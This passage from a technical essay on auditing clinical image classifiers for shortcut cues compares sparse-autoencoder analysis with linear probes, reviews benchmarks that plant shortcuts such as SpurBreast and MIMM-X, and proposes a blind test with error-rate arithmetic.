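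Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Descriptions of these latents had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those of a normal BatchTopK SAE.

This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The model's activations have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large have a similarity near zero, so a component of 0.6 is large. A stricter test fixes the encoder at random values, and about 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7.

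A latent's description can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A mistake like this could lead an auditor to take a disease latent for a formatting cue, or the reverse. Testing the description on near misses catches many of these mistakes.

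### Edits that create their own effect

Even if an auditor names a feature correctly, editing it can cause a false alarm by putting the model in a state that no patient's data would produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a patch changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

In a toy example, a model's activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the X-ray shows a drain and 0 otherwise, but doesn't affect the score. The second is 0 for every real X-ray, but changing it to 1 would raise the score by 4. An auditor looking for a direction that carries drain information and changes the score might choose (1, 1). An X-ray with a drain has the activation (1, 0), and one without has (0, 0). If the auditor copies the component along (1, 1) from the X-ray with a drain to the one without, the latter's activation becomes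 (0.5, 0.5) and its score rises by 2. This makes the model seem to use the drain, although drains in real X-rays don't affect its score.

An auditor could catch this by copying the whole activation or by adding a realistic drain to the X-ray itself. Either change produces (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged.

An SAE edit can also do damage if the auditor passes only the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model, because this discards the reconstruction error *e*. CAST avoids this by subtracting only the chosen latents' contribution, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the edited activation may still be unlike any natural one. They recommend using replacement values that occur naturally, making edits of equal size to other features, and measuring outputs that should not change.

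Even a precise edit is weak evidence that a latent matches one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether edits could, for example, make a language model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones, so a large set of random directions is enough for fairly precise edits.

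### SAEs against simpler methods

An audit with SAEs takes more resources than one with linear probes, so to be worthwhile, it should find something they miss. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2, a language model. For each task, they used validation results to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with SAE-based probes included. With ample data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the text changed between training and testing, they often did worse than an ordinary probe.

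One of the tasks, separating human from AI-written text, contained a spurious correlation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The SAE latent that best separated the two, with an AUROC of 0.82, responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. But an ordinary probe could have revealed the correlation too. When the team ran the probe on 2.8 million words and symbols from other texts, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

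Proponents reply that SAEs are for finding cues nobody has thought of. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and the survey both cite *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues. The survey accepts that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration beyond a predefined task.

The punctuation result partly answers this reply, because the ordinary probe needed only the task's own labels, and nobody had to suspect full stops beforehand. An auditor could do the same with an X-ray classifier by checking which unrelated images score highest. However, Kantamneni and colleagues concede that one probe identifies only the most relevant broad feature, whereas an SAE can separate several, as Goodfire's did with drains, ECG leads and burned-in text.

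The simpler methods have performed better than SAEs on known cues. The survey reports a benchmark for controlling a language model's output language, where a difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the SAE-based equivalent scored 42.3, though the two used different layers. It therefore makes sense to use SAEs to suggest cues, then test each cue with a probe and an edited image. Korznikov and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both say that their results should not be taken as a rejection of SAEs as a whole.

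### Planted and natural shortcuts

None of this evidence shows how often an internal audit would find a real clinical shortcut. That rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many natural shortcuts a clinical model has. The published ones, such as drains and laterality markers, are a biased sample because they include only shortcuts that somebody noticed.

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what the audit should find, but planted shortcuts are usually simpler than real ones. A black circle on a skin photograph is easy to see, is unrelated to the anatomy, and often predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. A real cue may be faint, occur together with severe disease, and contribute only a little to each diagnosis. Müller and Berens also note that a model may rely on several redundant shortcuts and use another when developers remove one. The detection rate for planted shortcuts therefore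 probably overstates how often an audit would find real ones.

Two teams that audit the same model independently could estimate how many natural shortcuts both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 shortcuts that later tests confirm, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their formula gives a total of 12 × 10/6 = 20 shortcuts, so the first team would have found about 60%. The formula assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the same obvious ones, the true total is higher and the first team has found a smaller share.

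### Test beds with real cues

A compromise is to take a cue that occurs naturally and select patients so that it predicts the label. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) did this with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients. The networks had to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. In each training set, one property differed between all the tumour slices and all the others. For example, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation images followed the same pattern, but the test images, from 150 other patients, did not. The table gives the results for a convolutional network and a transformer.

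| Property linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Planned surgery | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
| Menopause | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

The networks evidently relied on field strength and orientation, and ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. Field strength is an especially useful test for auditors because Won and colleagues could not distinguish images from the two field strengths by eye. Someone viewing the images that most activated a field-strength latent would see nothing unusual, but comparing each latent's activation with the scanner records could reveal the connection.

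The planned type of surgery, by contrast, matched the label perfectly in training, but the networks' test accuracy was only slightly below that of networks trained without a planted link, possibly because they had less training data. An auditor who reported surgery as a shortcut only because it correlated with the label would probably raise a false alarm.

SpurBreast is still partly artificial. Its correlations are perfect, which real ones rarely are, and its orientation cue came from flipping images during processing. Müller and Berens used weaker correlations that held for 95% of the training images. They linked pleural effusion to the patient's sex in chest X-rays from CheXpert. In eye scans, they linked drusen (deposits under the retina) to a faint filter that imitates equipment noise.

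Each network in the table was trained to predict the diagnosis from one pair of numbers and the confounder from another. The table gives the AUROC for the diagnosis on three test sets. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the confounder from the diagnosis pair, where 50% is chance. Rebalancing means showing the network rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder more often. The last method also penalises statistical dependence between the two pairs.

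| Task | Training | Original test set | No link | Link reversed | Confounder predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, sex | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Effusion, sex | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Effusion, sex | Rebalanced, with penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Drusen, filter | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Drusen, filter | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 80% |
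| Drusen, filter | Rebalanced, with penalty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 55% |

None of the original eye scans contained the filter, so the ordinary network's AUROC of 0.99 on them would have falsely reassured an auditor. Rebalancing raised the AUROC on the reversed eye scans from 0.74 to 0.90, though these results are noisy, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.09 across five training runs. A probe could still predict the filter almost as well after rebalancing. An auditor who relied on the probe would therefore have been about equally worried by both networks, although the rebalanced one seems to depend on the filter much less.

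This benchmark tests how well developers can correct a known shortcut, not whether auditors can find an unknown one. Its networks also learned to predict the confounder directly, which clinical models normally do not. But researchers could use the same three test sets to check whether an audit's findings are correct.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) mixed planted and natural correlations by linking pleural effusion to sex in CheXpert while leaving its relationship with age and other lung diseases unchanged. The uncorrected network's accuracy fell from 85.4% on validation images to 57.4% on images that reversed the planted link. Mixing the two kinds of correlation makes the data more like a real archive, but it also makes an audit harder to score. If an auditor reported that the network relied on age, the organisers would have to test that claim before calling it a false alarm.

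### A blind test

To measure both error rates, auditors need to examine models without knowing which ones use a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers partly followed this design, because some participants weren't warned about spurious signals. But they rated whether they would recommend a model and did not have to identify its shortcut.

For a clinical version, an organiser could train 40 networks. Twenty would rely on a shortcut. The link between cue and label would be weaker in some of these than in others, and some cues, such as field strength, would be invisible to the eye. The other 20 would include networks that encode a linked cue but barely use it, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms. The organiser would confirm whether each network relies on a shortcut by reversing the link in test images and, where possible, by editing the cue.

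One group of auditors would receive the networks' weights, a set of X-rays and the usual patient and scanner records. A second group would have the same X-rays, records and amount of time, but could see only the networks' outputs. Neither group would know how many networks used a shortcut. Comparing the groups' results would show whether internal analysis adds anything to behavioural testing.

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Auditors in this test would therefore have to name the cue and predict which patients' scores would change if someone edited it. Several auditors should examine each network independently to check whether they reach the same conclusion.

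The organiser should measure the false-positive rate per network, not per latent. If an auditor tests 10,000 latents and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false positive, the audit will wrongly flag about ten latents in a sound network.

Forty networks would give only rough estimates. If auditors found 16 of the 20 shortcuts, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a standard error of nine percentage points. If they raised no false alarms on the other 20 networks, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would still be 14%.

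That uncertainty matters because shortcuts may be uncommon among the models that hospitals consider. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, and auditors flag 80% of those models and 14% of the others. They would flag 80 models correctly and 126 wrongly, so about three in five alarms would be false. They would also clear 794 models, including 20 that rely on a shortcut.
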